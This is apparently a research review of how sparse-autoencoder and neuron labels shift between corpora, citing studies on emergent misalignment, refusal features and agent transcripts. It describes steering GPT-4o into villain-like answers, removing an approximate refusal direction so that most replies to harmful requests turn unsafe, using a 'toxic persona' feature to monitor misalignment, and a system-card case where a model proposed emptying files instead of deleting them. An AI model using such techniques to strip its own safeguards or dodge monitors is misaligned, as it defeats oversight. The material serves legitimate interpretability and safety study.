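To test the label on #10 more directly, the group collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, picked out the prompts that describe a rule-breaking character in detail. The feature's peak activation separated these from the ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The second figure is better evidence for the label because both sets are jailbreaks and only one describes such a character. Prompt length may explain part of the separation, though, since a prompt that describes a character in detail is likely to be long, and a long prompt gives the feature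 more chances to reach a high peak. Comparing prompts of similar length would remove this advantage.

Steering provides causal evidence. When the group added #10's direction to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a cartoon villain. When asked which historical events it would change, it proposed expanding slavery in North America for its own profit. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. The group had selected #10 for its effect on misalignment, so the style of the answers supports the label independently, but the size of the effect does not. Steering with #10 led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with #31 could produce factual errors.

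The labels of some other features don't suggest their effect. The group labelled #401 "misc. fiction/narration" and #573 "first person narrative", yet both are among the ten features that most strongly cause misalignment. Steering towards fiction might lead the model to act out unpleasant characters, or the top examples may not show what matters about these features. A researcher who searched the labels for signs of misalignment would have missed both.

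Feature #10 was also useful for monitoring. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, before the model gave any misaligned answers on the test prompts. But it was not very active in some models that became slightly incoherent and gave harmful answers after training on text written by people. The group suspects that these models misbehave for a different reason.

### Feature drift after fine-tuning

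In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of new text from the effect of a new model. They studied six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and the chat versions of those models. For each base model, they trained SAEs on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, an open pretraining dataset, and measured how much of the activation variance the SAEs failed to explain.

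The unexplained share rose by about 5% (apparently percentage points) when the group switched the text from SlimPajama to chats, and by another 2–3% when they switched from the base model to the chat model. Changing the text therefore had about twice the effect of changing the model. Kissane and colleagues also found that training on chats mattered more than training on the chat model. The Qwen models were an exception, with little loss from either change. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the many conversations in the data used to train Qwen's base models.

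An SAE can reconstruct a chat model's activations well even if it uses different features than it does for the base model. To check for this, Galichin and colleagues ran identical SlimPajama text through the base and chat versions of each model. They looked only at tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, typically 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the sets of active features for the two models had a Jaccard index between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE kept exactly 100 features per token, so the two sets shared about 18 to 67 features.

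The group calls this *feature drift*, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire. The figures probably overstate how common it is, because the group measured overlap only where the two models disagreed most. Some features may also have been close to the cutoff, where a small change can switch them off.

Their case study concerned refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the SAE's features by how much more they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same. The group then used each set of 64 to approximate the chat model's refusal direction and tested the result on the chat model:

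| Source of the 64 features | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe replies to harmful requests after removing the approximation | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | below 5% |

Before any intervention, nearly all replies to harmful requests were safe. The features that fire on harmful requests in the chat model therefore have a strong effect on refusal, even though the SAE learned them from a base model that doesn't refuse.

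The small overlap may not be entirely due to fine-tuning. The chat model received the requests in its chat template, while the base model received them as plain text followed by a line break. The group took activations from each prompt's last token, so some features may have changed because that token was different. Running both models on the same plain-text prompts would help separate the two causes.

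Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts the model already has. This suggests that a dictionary can remain useful after fine-tuning, though its labels may not. A label usually describes the text on which a feature fires, and drift changes which text that is. The feature's direction stays the same, so a description of its effect on the output may remain accurate for longer, although fine-tuning also changes the later layers that use that direction.

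### A feature for invented numbers

One feature's label seems to have remained accurate when researchers moved in the opposite direction, from a specialised dataset to general chats. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) searched for features that fire when a model answering a question or writing a summary goes beyond the documents supplied in its prompt. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, contains nearly 18,000 answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported claims.

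Feature 22790 in Llama 3.1 8B was among the most informative. GPT-5 labelled it "unsupported numeric/time specifics" after reading 24 examples, half with the strongest activations and half from across the activation range. In one example, the model wrote that someone was 34 when the source gave no age.

Xiong and colleagues then searched the first 10,000 samples of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which they describe as part of the SAE's training corpus. They report that the feature consistently fired when a reply was about to give a specific number or date that was probably invented. They print two examples, a medical summary that says a patient has been ill for two days and a summary of a German phone bill, where the feature fired just before "March 2023".

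This is encouraging, but two examples don't show how often the label is right. A feature that fired before any number or date could produce the same examples, so the test also needs chats with correct numbers. The group reports a correlation of 0.67 between the real activations and those GPT-5 predicted from the label, but it measured this on 24 other RAGTruth passages, not on chats.

Xiong and colleagues did test supported numbers on a similar feature, 37877, which fires on precise numbers that aren't in the supplied documents. When they edited a document to make the model's number correct, the activation fell sharply. In a question-answering example, it also fell when they removed the documents, even though nothing then supported the number. The feature seems to respond to a mismatch between an answer and its source. "Invented numbers" would be too broad a label, because the feature might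 not fire when the model invents a number in a chat with no source.

Feature 22790 also affects the output in the opposite way from what its label might suggest. After "at the age of", the model wrote "25" when the feature was switched off and "an unspecified age" when its activation was set very high. The researchers suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that a detail may lack support. Someone who took the label to mean that the feature causes invented numbers might suppress it, but in this example the model still invented an age with the feature off.

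### What is different about agentic text

Agentic text records a model's work on a task over many steps, including its plans, its tool calls and their results. Much of this text comes from neither a user nor the model. A web page, a file listing or an error message may fill most of a transcript, and control tokens separate these from the model's own words. Transcripts can also be very long: a single game in one of the agent studies below takes about 50,000 tokens, while OpenAI trained its SAE on passages of 1,024.

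Repetition in agent transcripts makes top-activating examples harder to interpret. An agent may receive the same kind of list and write the same kind of command at every step, so a feature that responds to their format can look as if it responds to the agent's decision. Several top examples may also be near-copies from a single transcript.

Few studies seem to have directly tested feature labels on agentic text. Most of the available work instead tests whether the features are useful on such text. The most useful test of a label written from pretraining text would measure how well it predicts the feature's activations on tool calls, tool output and the model's own messages separately.

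Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) come closest to a negative result in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. About a third of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. It often tried to use a search box that did not exist.

Aghzal and colleagues applied an SAE trained on ordinary text and compared feature activations before invented actions with those before valid ones. The ten features with the largest differences mostly promoted words with no clear connection to the error. They argue that SAEs trained on text may lack features for things like choosing a tool or keeping track of a goal.

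The experiment doesn't show that the training corpus caused the result. The group examined only the tokens of the action list, at a single late layer, and judged the features by the words they promote. A relevant feature could appear in another layer or at the point where the model chooses its action. Training a second SAE on agent transcripts would have tested the explanation directly.

The model's activations did contain information about the error. A linear probe on an earlier layer predicted invented actions with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering along another probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But when the group changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction was partly tied to the prompt's format. A feature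 label based on one agent's transcripts could fail on another's for the same reason, even if the two agents do similar work.

Some researchers start from the agent's behaviour instead of existing labels. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) trains SAEs to study why agents call tools unnecessarily, and ranks features by whether the model called a tool. The chosen features are therefore more likely to be relevant to the decision. As with the reasoning features selected by contrast, they still need testing on prompts that contain the usual cues for a tool call but don't require one.

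### Reading long transcripts

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used features to study how an agent changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. The agent was a version of Qwen3, but the features came from a Gemma Scope 2 SAE for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma processed the game transcripts, so its features describe the text of the games rather than the agent's internal state.

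The group cut each transcript into overlapping passages of 1,024 tokens. They counted a feature's activations only on the agent's own output, excluding the system prompt, updates about the game and replies from tools. This prevents a feature from ranking highly just because it responds to tool output. However, because the passages are short, Gemma cannot connect a betrayal with a promise made 10,000 tokens earlier.

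Yan and colleagues looked for features whose activity rose or fell during training, and had a language model label them and combine related ones into groups. To test the descriptions, they showed language-model judges two short samples, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. The descriptions significantly improved the judges' answers for 26 of 29 groups of features but only 9 of 20 single features. Successful descriptions covered behaviors such as writing "Wait" before correcting a mistake and using a Napoleonic persona with royal titles.

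This check uses agentic text, but it tests whether a description helps to date a sample, not whether it predicts when the feature fires. One sample in each pair came from text on which the feature had fired, so the judges saw clearer examples than they would in random text. In a separate study with human users, even features that had seemed interesting and helpful could make users perform worse on the task.

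The number of activations is another obstacle. If 64 features fire on each token, a turn of 1,000 tokens produces 64,000 activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary attempt to reduce this number by averaging the activations over a whole turn and training an SAE on the averages. The turn then has only as many active features as a single token normally would.

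In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature identified wrong answers to number puzzles. When a language model judged which features better described a whole turn, it chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. Ordinary features, which often refer to specific words in a turn, were better for picking out the turn from ten random ones, with 95% accuracy compared with 74%.

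Anthropic reports that the improvement held on turns 150 times longer than the training average. Both SAEs were trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, so this is evidence that the features remain useful on longer turns, but it doesn't show how they would activate on tool calls or pages of tool output.

AI companies already use such methods in *system cards*, the reports they publish about new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was Anthropic's first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent guide to the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search that flags transcripts from the model's training in which a feature's activation reaches the 99th percentile. In one flagged transcript, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt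 and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired on words such as "dishonest".

The label seems apt for that transcript, but the search selected the transcript for its unusually high activation. The example alone doesn't show which corpus the label came from or how often the feature fires in harmless coding sessions. The feature might respond to words about wrongdoing, whether or not the model is doing anything wrong. Two kinds of transcript would help test this: those where the model uses a similar workaround without describing it in moral terms, and those where it calls a method "dishonest" while reviewing someone else's code.

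## Autoencoders trained on specialised or model-generated text

Researchers have trained SAEs on chats, physics text, medical exam questions and text written by the language model itself. But SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on identical text can learn different dictionaries.

### How common a concept must be to get a feature

A feature is useful in training only to the extent that it lowers the SAE's average loss. Suppose that concept $c$ appears on a share $p_c$ of tokens, and that a dedicated feature would lower the loss on those tokens by $g_c$. The average loss then falls by

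$$\Delta_c = p_c\,g_c$$

If a common word appears once in 10,000 tokens and its feature reduces the loss by 1 unit each time, $\Delta_c$ is 0.0001. For a disease that appears once in 10 million tokens, $\Delta_c$ is only 0.0000005, even if its feature reduces the loss by 5 units each time. When the dictionary has room for only one of these features, training favours the one for the word. On a medical corpus where the disease appears once in 20,000 tokens, $\Delta_c$ for the disease rises to 0.00025, and training favours its feature instead.

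This is a simplification, because $g_c$ depends on what the other features already cover. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A dedicated feature for the city would then add little. The reconstruction can therefore contain a concept that no feature's label mentions.

To measure the effect of frequency, the group took 100–200 single-word names each for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They looked for features specific to each name in their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and counted how often the name occurred in text resembling the SAE training corpus. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features (those that fired at least once in 10 million tokens). The SAEs had roughly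 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features, so the largest one typically had features for names that appeared about once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that this rule may follow from Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. A dictionary that covers the $N$ most common concepts would then include concepts with frequencies down to about $1/N$. The count of live features is somewhat uncertain, because some features counted as dead may only have been rare. A feature that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million.

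Even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all. The frequency results can't show whether the missing features were due to the SAE's training text or the model's, because the two were so similar that a name rare in one was also rare in the other. Separating the two effects requires changing the SAE's training text while keeping the model the same.

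### Adding text about a rare topic

In 2024, a team at Anthropic wanted features specific to biological weapons, but Sonnet's largest SAE had few of them. The closest features concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE training corpus, the most important feature for predicting harmful biology prompts was one that responded to text about modifying pathogens. Sonnet itself hadn't changed, so the shortage of such features probably came from the SAE's original training text.

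The team called this result preliminary, gave no figures for the improvement, and didn't report whether the SAE lost features on other topics. The new features might partly reflect the style of the synthetic text. Testing them on documents written by people would help rule this out.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, made a more controlled comparison. They began with an SAE that had learned 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2B from OpenWebText. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from OpenWebText, then fine-tuned the SAE on that text. The baseline was the same SAE fine-tuned on ordinary OpenWebText, so additional training alone can't explain any difference. With the same number of features active, the physics version preserved the model's predictions better on physics papers. Its features also promoted more of the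 rare words in those papers.

When Muhamed and colleagues retrieved physics text by matching keywords instead of meaning, the SAE did much worse on a separate set of physics instructions. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens improved the results on physics papers but worsened them on the instructions. The SAE had apparently adapted to the way physics papers are written as well as to their subject.

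### Removing gender from a job classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised features are more useful for editing a model. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could guess the profession from the person's gender. They then switched off SAE features linked to gender and tested the classifier on men and women in both jobs. The table shows the edited classifier's accuracy on the worst-performing of these four groups, before and after retraining. Without editing, this accuracy was 24.4%.

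| SAE used for editing | Edited classifier | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to one eighth of its features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, fine-tuned on biographies | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Fine-tuning on 8 million tokens of retrieved text raised the accuracy of the edited classifier by 12.5 percentage points, but the advantage almost disappeared after retraining. It remained large only when the researchers had removed most of the dictionary. This suggests that specialised text helps most when an SAE has too few features for the domain. Unlike in the physics experiment, the general SAE received no extra training, so part of the gain could come from longer training.

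The specialised SAE also had more features active on the biographies, 908 compared with 602. But more features did not mean clearer ones. On physics text, labels for the ordinary fine-tuned SAE predicted activations no better than labels for the baseline. Muhamed and colleagues got better labels by changing the loss:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and a larger $t$ gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and $t$ is 1, the second gets 88% of the weight instead of half. Rare concepts tend to have high losses, so this weighting has much the same effect as adding more text about them. In a small test on children's stories, it slightly increased the average error.

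### An SAE for medical text

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs entirely on medical questions and answers, using 195,000 examples with about 50 million tokens. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared their SAEs with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs of the same sizes. On medical text, their SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance and better preserved the model's predictions. The improvement held across a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

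Some of this gain could have come from learning the format of the examples rather than their medical content. About 94% of the examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and the group had put every example into a uniform format that Google's SAEs would rarely have seen. The group also trained on 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, which left very little of the corpus for testing on unseen text.

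The medical SAE had features for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations, while the examples from Gemma Scope included features for the words "often" and "used". But the labels for common words predicted activations just as well as the medical labels, with F1 scores up to 0.99, so a high score doesn't show that a feature is medically useful.

Some labels may also be too medical. One feature in the medical SAE fires on "prolapse" in sentences about heart valves and the uterus. O'Neill and colleagues call it a "lapse feature" but list it among the clinically relevant ones. If it also fires on "relapse" or "time-lapse", it detects the word fragment "lapse". They label a Gemma Scope feature "image and imaging in medical contexts", and the published examples are all medical. If that feature also fires on holiday photographs, "in medical contexts" describes only the corpus the examples came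 from.

### What specialisation might cost

Neither Muhamed and colleagues nor O'Neill and colleagues measured, in their main results, how well their SAEs worked outside the chosen domain. As a rough comparison, Kissane and colleagues' chat-trained SAE explained about 7 percentage points less variance on Pile text than their Pile-trained SAE. The gap might be larger for a medical SAE, because exam questions cover a much narrower range than chats.

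Training an SAE on specialised text may also have a drawback within the domain, if broad features split into narrower ones as they do in larger SAEs. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. O'Neill and colleagues attribute splitting to broad training text and expect specialised text to reduce it. The opposite seems at least as likely, because a specialised corpus leaves more features available for each concept in the domain, as a larger dictionary does. O'Neill and colleagues didn't count splits in their main results, so the question remains open.

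Splitting can make a label less reliable even when every feature looks clear. Suppose an SAE has a broad "infection" feature and a narrow one for mononucleosis. It can reduce its sparsity penalty by activating only the narrow feature when a text mentions mononucleosis, which leaves the "infection" feature off. This is called *feature absorption*. A researcher who monitored the "infection" feature would miss some infections, particularly those common enough in the corpus to have their own features.

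### Training on the model's own text

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained each model's SAE on text that the model had generated from only its beginning-of-text token, usually about 100 million tokens. They avoided an outside corpus because they worried that text unfamiliar to the model might lead the SAE to learn features of the text that the model doesn't use.

They evaluated the SAEs with two ratios. For the *shared-feature ratio*, they trained two SAEs on the same text from different random starting weights, or *seeds*. They paired each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity between directions. If $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $\mathbf{d}'_{m(j)}$ is the direction of its partner, and each SAE has $F$ features, then

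$$\text{shared-feature ratio} = \frac{\#\{j : \cos(\mathbf{d}_j,\mathbf{d}'_{m(j)}) \ge 0.7\}}{F}$$

The *fake-feature ratio* is the share of features that fire more than 10% of the time on random sequences of tokens. The group considers these features "fake" because random sequences contain no meaningful text for them to respond to.

The shared-feature ratios depended on which corpus the model's own text was compared with. The first two rows of the table use instruction datasets, which are unlike these Pythia models' training data, and the other rows use broader corpora.

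| Model | Own text | Other corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71.5% | Alpaca 71.4%, Open-Instruct 71.3%, FLAN 61.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29.1% | Alpaca 22.3%, Open-Instruct 22.1%, FLAN 12.8% |
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | Pile 54.1%, FineWeb 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | Pile 57.8%, FineWeb 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | Pile 38.9%, FineWeb 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | Pile 22.2%, FineWeb 22.5% |
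| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | Pile 10.7%, FineWeb 9.4% |

The model's own text did clearly better than FLAN, and for the larger Pythia model it did better than all three instruction datasets. For the smaller Pythia model, its lead over Alpaca was about 10 features out of 14,336. The model's own text did worse than the Pile for all five models in the lower rows, and worse than FineWeb, a large web collection, for four of them. Each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

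Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is already familiar to these models and more varied than the text they generate without a prompt. For example, the first tokens of the texts Gemma generated covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary. Concepts that rarely appear in a model's unprompted text would also be rare in the generated corpus, so the frequency problem remains.

The other tests favoured the model's own text more often. Classifiers that used SAE reconstructions did best in 12 of 18 comparisons when the SAE was trained on that text. These SAEs also had a lower fake-feature ratio in 5 of 7 models, all except the two Pythia models. But the ratio has a narrow range. The GPT-2 SAEs had 48 of their 12,288 features active at a time, so at most 480 features, or 3.9%, could fire on more than a tenth of tokens. A feature that fires on random tokens also isn't necessarily fake, since it might represent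 something real that doesn't depend on meaning, such as a token's position. The group didn't inspect individual features to check this.

### Different features from identical text

The low shared-feature ratios for some models mean that a feature can be missing from a dictionary even when the corpus hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if it matched the same feature in the other SAE when they compared the weights that detect features and when they compared feature directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

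For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them. For Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. The shared proportion fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older ReLU design shared a larger proportion of their features than TopK SAEs.

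Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Both SAEs were trained on the same part of the Pile. If the first had instead been trained on legal documents and the second on web pages, a researcher would probably have attributed the citation feature to the legal text.

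The amount of training text has a large effect too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on between 5 and 50 million tokens of FineWeb and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used the same strict definition of a shared feature:

| Training tokens | Shared with the 500M SAE, BatchTopK | Shared with the 500M SAE, ReLU |
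|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between tokens. SAEs trained on much less text reconstructed almost as well as those trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction is little evidence that individual features would survive further training. O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical SAEs on 49 million tokens, so those features may not survive further training either.

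The true agreement could be even lower than these figures. In two of the three pairs of matched features that Ghosh and colleagues published, both features have the same position in their dictionaries. That would be unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, and sharing those weights would make the SAEs more alike.

They also showed that, with the number of activations held fixed, selecting unusually different ones instead of a random sample gave better label scores in 79% of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. Studies that change the corpus may change the variety of activations as well as the subject matter.

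Two SAEs with a low match rate can still contain the same information, because different sets of features can describe the same activations. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that features that vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that recur between runs. This makes the disagreement less serious for reconstruction, but a researcher who wants to label or monitor a particular feature still can't count on finding it in another run.

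### Comparing a change of corpus with a change of seed

A difference between two dictionaries is evidence of a corpus effect only if it is larger than a change of seed alone would produce. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a LessWrong forum post, makes this comparison for GPT-2 small. Each SAE has 12,288 features, and the table shows how many features in one SAE had a close match in another. TinyStories is a synthetic collection of simple stories, and the other corpora are mostly web text.

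| Difference between the two SAEs | Features with a close match |
|---|---|
| Seed only, both trained on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Seed only, both trained on TinyStories | 56% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile or TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama or TinyStories | 6% |

Every change of corpus reduced the overlap more than a change of seed did. If $s_{AA}$ and $s_{BB}$ are the match rates between seeds on corpora $A$ and $B$, and $s_{AB}$ is the rate between the two corpora, the additional effect of the corpus is

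$$\frac{s_{AA}+s_{BB}}{2}-s_{AB}$$

For OpenWebText and TinyStories, this is about 40 percentage points. The listed settings suggest that the SAEs for different corpora started from the same seed, which would make them more alike and the estimate conservative. But the post covers only one small model and allows several features to match the same one, so its 55% can't be compared with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B.

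Differences between random seeds are unlikely to explain why the specialised SAEs reconstruct better. Muhamed and colleagues averaged their physics results over three seeds, and O'Neill and colleagues saw improvements in two models and at many dictionary sizes. There is weaker evidence that the added text produced a particular feature, such as the one for modifying pathogens, because no one has shown how often that feature appears in repeated runs with and without the text. This check matters most for rare concepts, because Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired least often were the least likely to reappear with a new seed.

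## What the cases share and where they differ

In all of these cases, a description of a unit fitted one set of inputs but failed, or seemed to change, on another. The failures have at least five causes, and the right fix depends on the cause. For example, a larger sample fixes some failures but doesn't correct a label based on the wrong property.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

Sometimes a corpus contains only one of the things a unit responds to. The standard example is neuron 221 in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The Quora sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of a song, those from a Wikipedia-based dataset began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking out an object such as a business card. Researchers can recognise this cause when a unit still fires on the labelled concept but also fires strongly on new text without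 it.

The opposite error occurs when a unit covers only part of a concept's range, so that the concept is present but the unit stays off. Karne's features did this when they fired on a sentence in English and Russian but not in Serbian. Feature absorption can cause the same error within one language. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Chanin and colleagues (2025) that shows why SAE training might favour it. Suppose a general concept has direction $\mathbf{w}_1$ and a more specific one, which never occurs without it, has direction $\mathbf{w}_2$. The directions are at right angles and have length 1. When both concepts are present, the model's activation vector is $\mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2$. The SAE can lower the general feature's activation from 1 to $1-\delta$ and add the missing part to the specific feature's direction:

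$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{w}_1 + 1\cdot(\mathbf{w}_2+\delta\,\mathbf{w}_1) = \mathbf{w}_1+\mathbf{w}_2$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, but the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ increases. If the penalty weights each activation by the length of its direction, it still falls, from 2 to about 1.41. At $\delta=1$, the general feature is off whenever the specific one is on. Its top-activating examples don't show this, because they all still contain the general concept.

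This one simple case doesn't prove that trained SAEs behave this way, but Chanin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words beginning with S didn't fire on "short", but a feature for that particular word did. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other feature had little effect.

A label can also be based on a property that all the examples share by accident. Both errors then occur, because the unit fires on the property without the concept and stays off on the concept without the property. Detecting this requires inputs that contain one without the other, such as ordinary text with "wait" added and reasoning without cue words. Head L10H7 partly fits this pattern, because the original templates tested it only on names, and McDougall and colleagues found that it suppresses many other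 words too.

When researchers train an SAE on new text, the feature itself may be different. They can check by running the same sentence through both SAEs. A fixed unit has the same activation on a sentence regardless of which corpus the sentence came from, so a different activation means a different unit. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* kept the text the same by taking the examples for both SAEs from the same chats. But the new training text may not be the cause of a difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that a new random seed alone can also change many features.

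Finally, the sample may be too small. A trigger that occurs in one passage in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000 passages. A researcher can check for this by drawing another sample from the same corpus. If the label changes, the difference can't be due to the kind of text. If it stays the same across several large samples but changes on a new corpus, sample size is an unlikely explanation.

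The table sorts the main cases by cause. "Likely" marks a cause with fairly direct evidence, and "possible" marks one that the studies didn't rule out. For newly trained SAEs, the last column refers to too few training runs.

| Case | Only one trigger in the corpus | Part of the concept's range | Property shared by accident | New features | Sample too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 221 in BERT | likely | | possible | | possible |
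| Scene-classifier neurons on two picture collections | possible | | possible | | possible |
| Head L10H7 on sentences about giving | likely | | likely | | |
| Neurons named after facts | | | possible | | |
| Answerability features tested by Heindrich and colleagues | | possible | possible | | |
| Features selected for reasoning | | | likely | | |
| Content features tested in Serbian | | likely | possible | | |
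| Refusal features from web text and chats | | | | likely | possible |
| "Toxic persona" feature on web pages and chats | likely | | possible | | |
| SAEs trained on physics or medical text | | | possible | likely | possible |

No single cause stands out for the scene classifier, because the pictures were not the only thing that changed. The answerability features are also hard to classify, because they may detect answerability only in certain kinds of question, or they may detect something that correlates with it in SQuAD. Testing them on items that differ only in whether the passage contains the answer would help distinguish these two explanations.

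### The same unit in two corpora

A unit's apparent meaning can change even when both corpora contain all of its triggers. In an invented example, a unit fires on 90% of texts about concept A, on 30% of texts about concept B, and on nothing else. No text is about both. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the corpus that concern each concept, the share of the unit's firings that come from A is

$$\text{share}_A = \frac{0.9\,p_A}{0.9\,p_A+0.3\,p_B}$$

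The table gives the number of firings in a million texts from each of two corpora:

| | Texts about A | Texts about B | Firings on A | Firings on B | Share from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First corpus | 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 300 | about 97% |
| Second corpus | 0.01% | 2% | 90 | 6,000 | about 1.5% |

A researcher who looked at random firings in the first corpus would call this an "A unit" and might dismiss its firings on B as noise. In the second corpus, the same researcher would call it a "B unit", even though the unit hasn't changed. In both corpora, the unit fires three times as often per A text as per B text, so the ratio of its firings on A to its firings on B is three times the corpus's ratio of A texts to B texts.

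The top examples from two corpora can match even when the unit usually fires on different topics in each. Suppose the unit's activation never exceeds 5 on texts about A but reaches 8 on some texts about B. If at least 20 of the 300 firings on B in the first corpus exceed 5, the top 20 examples will all be about B, even though 97% of the firings are on A. The top 20 in the second corpus will almost certainly be about B as well. A reader would then label the unit "B" from either list, although that label describes only 3% of its firings in the first corpus.

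Real units can respond this much more strongly to one corpus than to another. In the BERT study, the researchers compared the range of each neuron's top ten activations between every pair of corpora. The ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence from the other, so the top ten for the combined corpora would have come entirely from one of them.

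The top sentences were also unusual for their own corpus. The 1% of Quora sentences that lay farthest from the others in BERT's activation space filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One sentence, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. The illusion remained when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so unusual sentences don't fully explain it.

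### Whether a corpus-specific label is an error

On one view, a label that fits only one corpus is a mistake. The BERT study takes this view, calling the apparent meanings of neuron 221 an illusion. A label is supposed to describe the unit, and three incompatible descriptions can't all be right.

On the other view, a unit may have a real but limited role that its label names correctly without stating the limits. Karne argues that many features carry meaning across languages, but that we should read their labels as claims about the kind of text most common in the model's training data. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might detect deception well in English but poorly in Serbian.

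The second view explains some cases better, but it can also be used to defend almost any label. For example, someone could defend the label "questions about songs" for neuron 221 by adding "on Quora". A label limited to one corpus is justified only if it predicts the unit's activations on new text from that corpus, including weak and moderate ones. In BERT, labels for dataset-level concepts pass this test, but labels for local concepts, which cover only a small cluster of sentences, do not. The BERT study found evidence of both kinds of concept, so neither view is right about every neuron.

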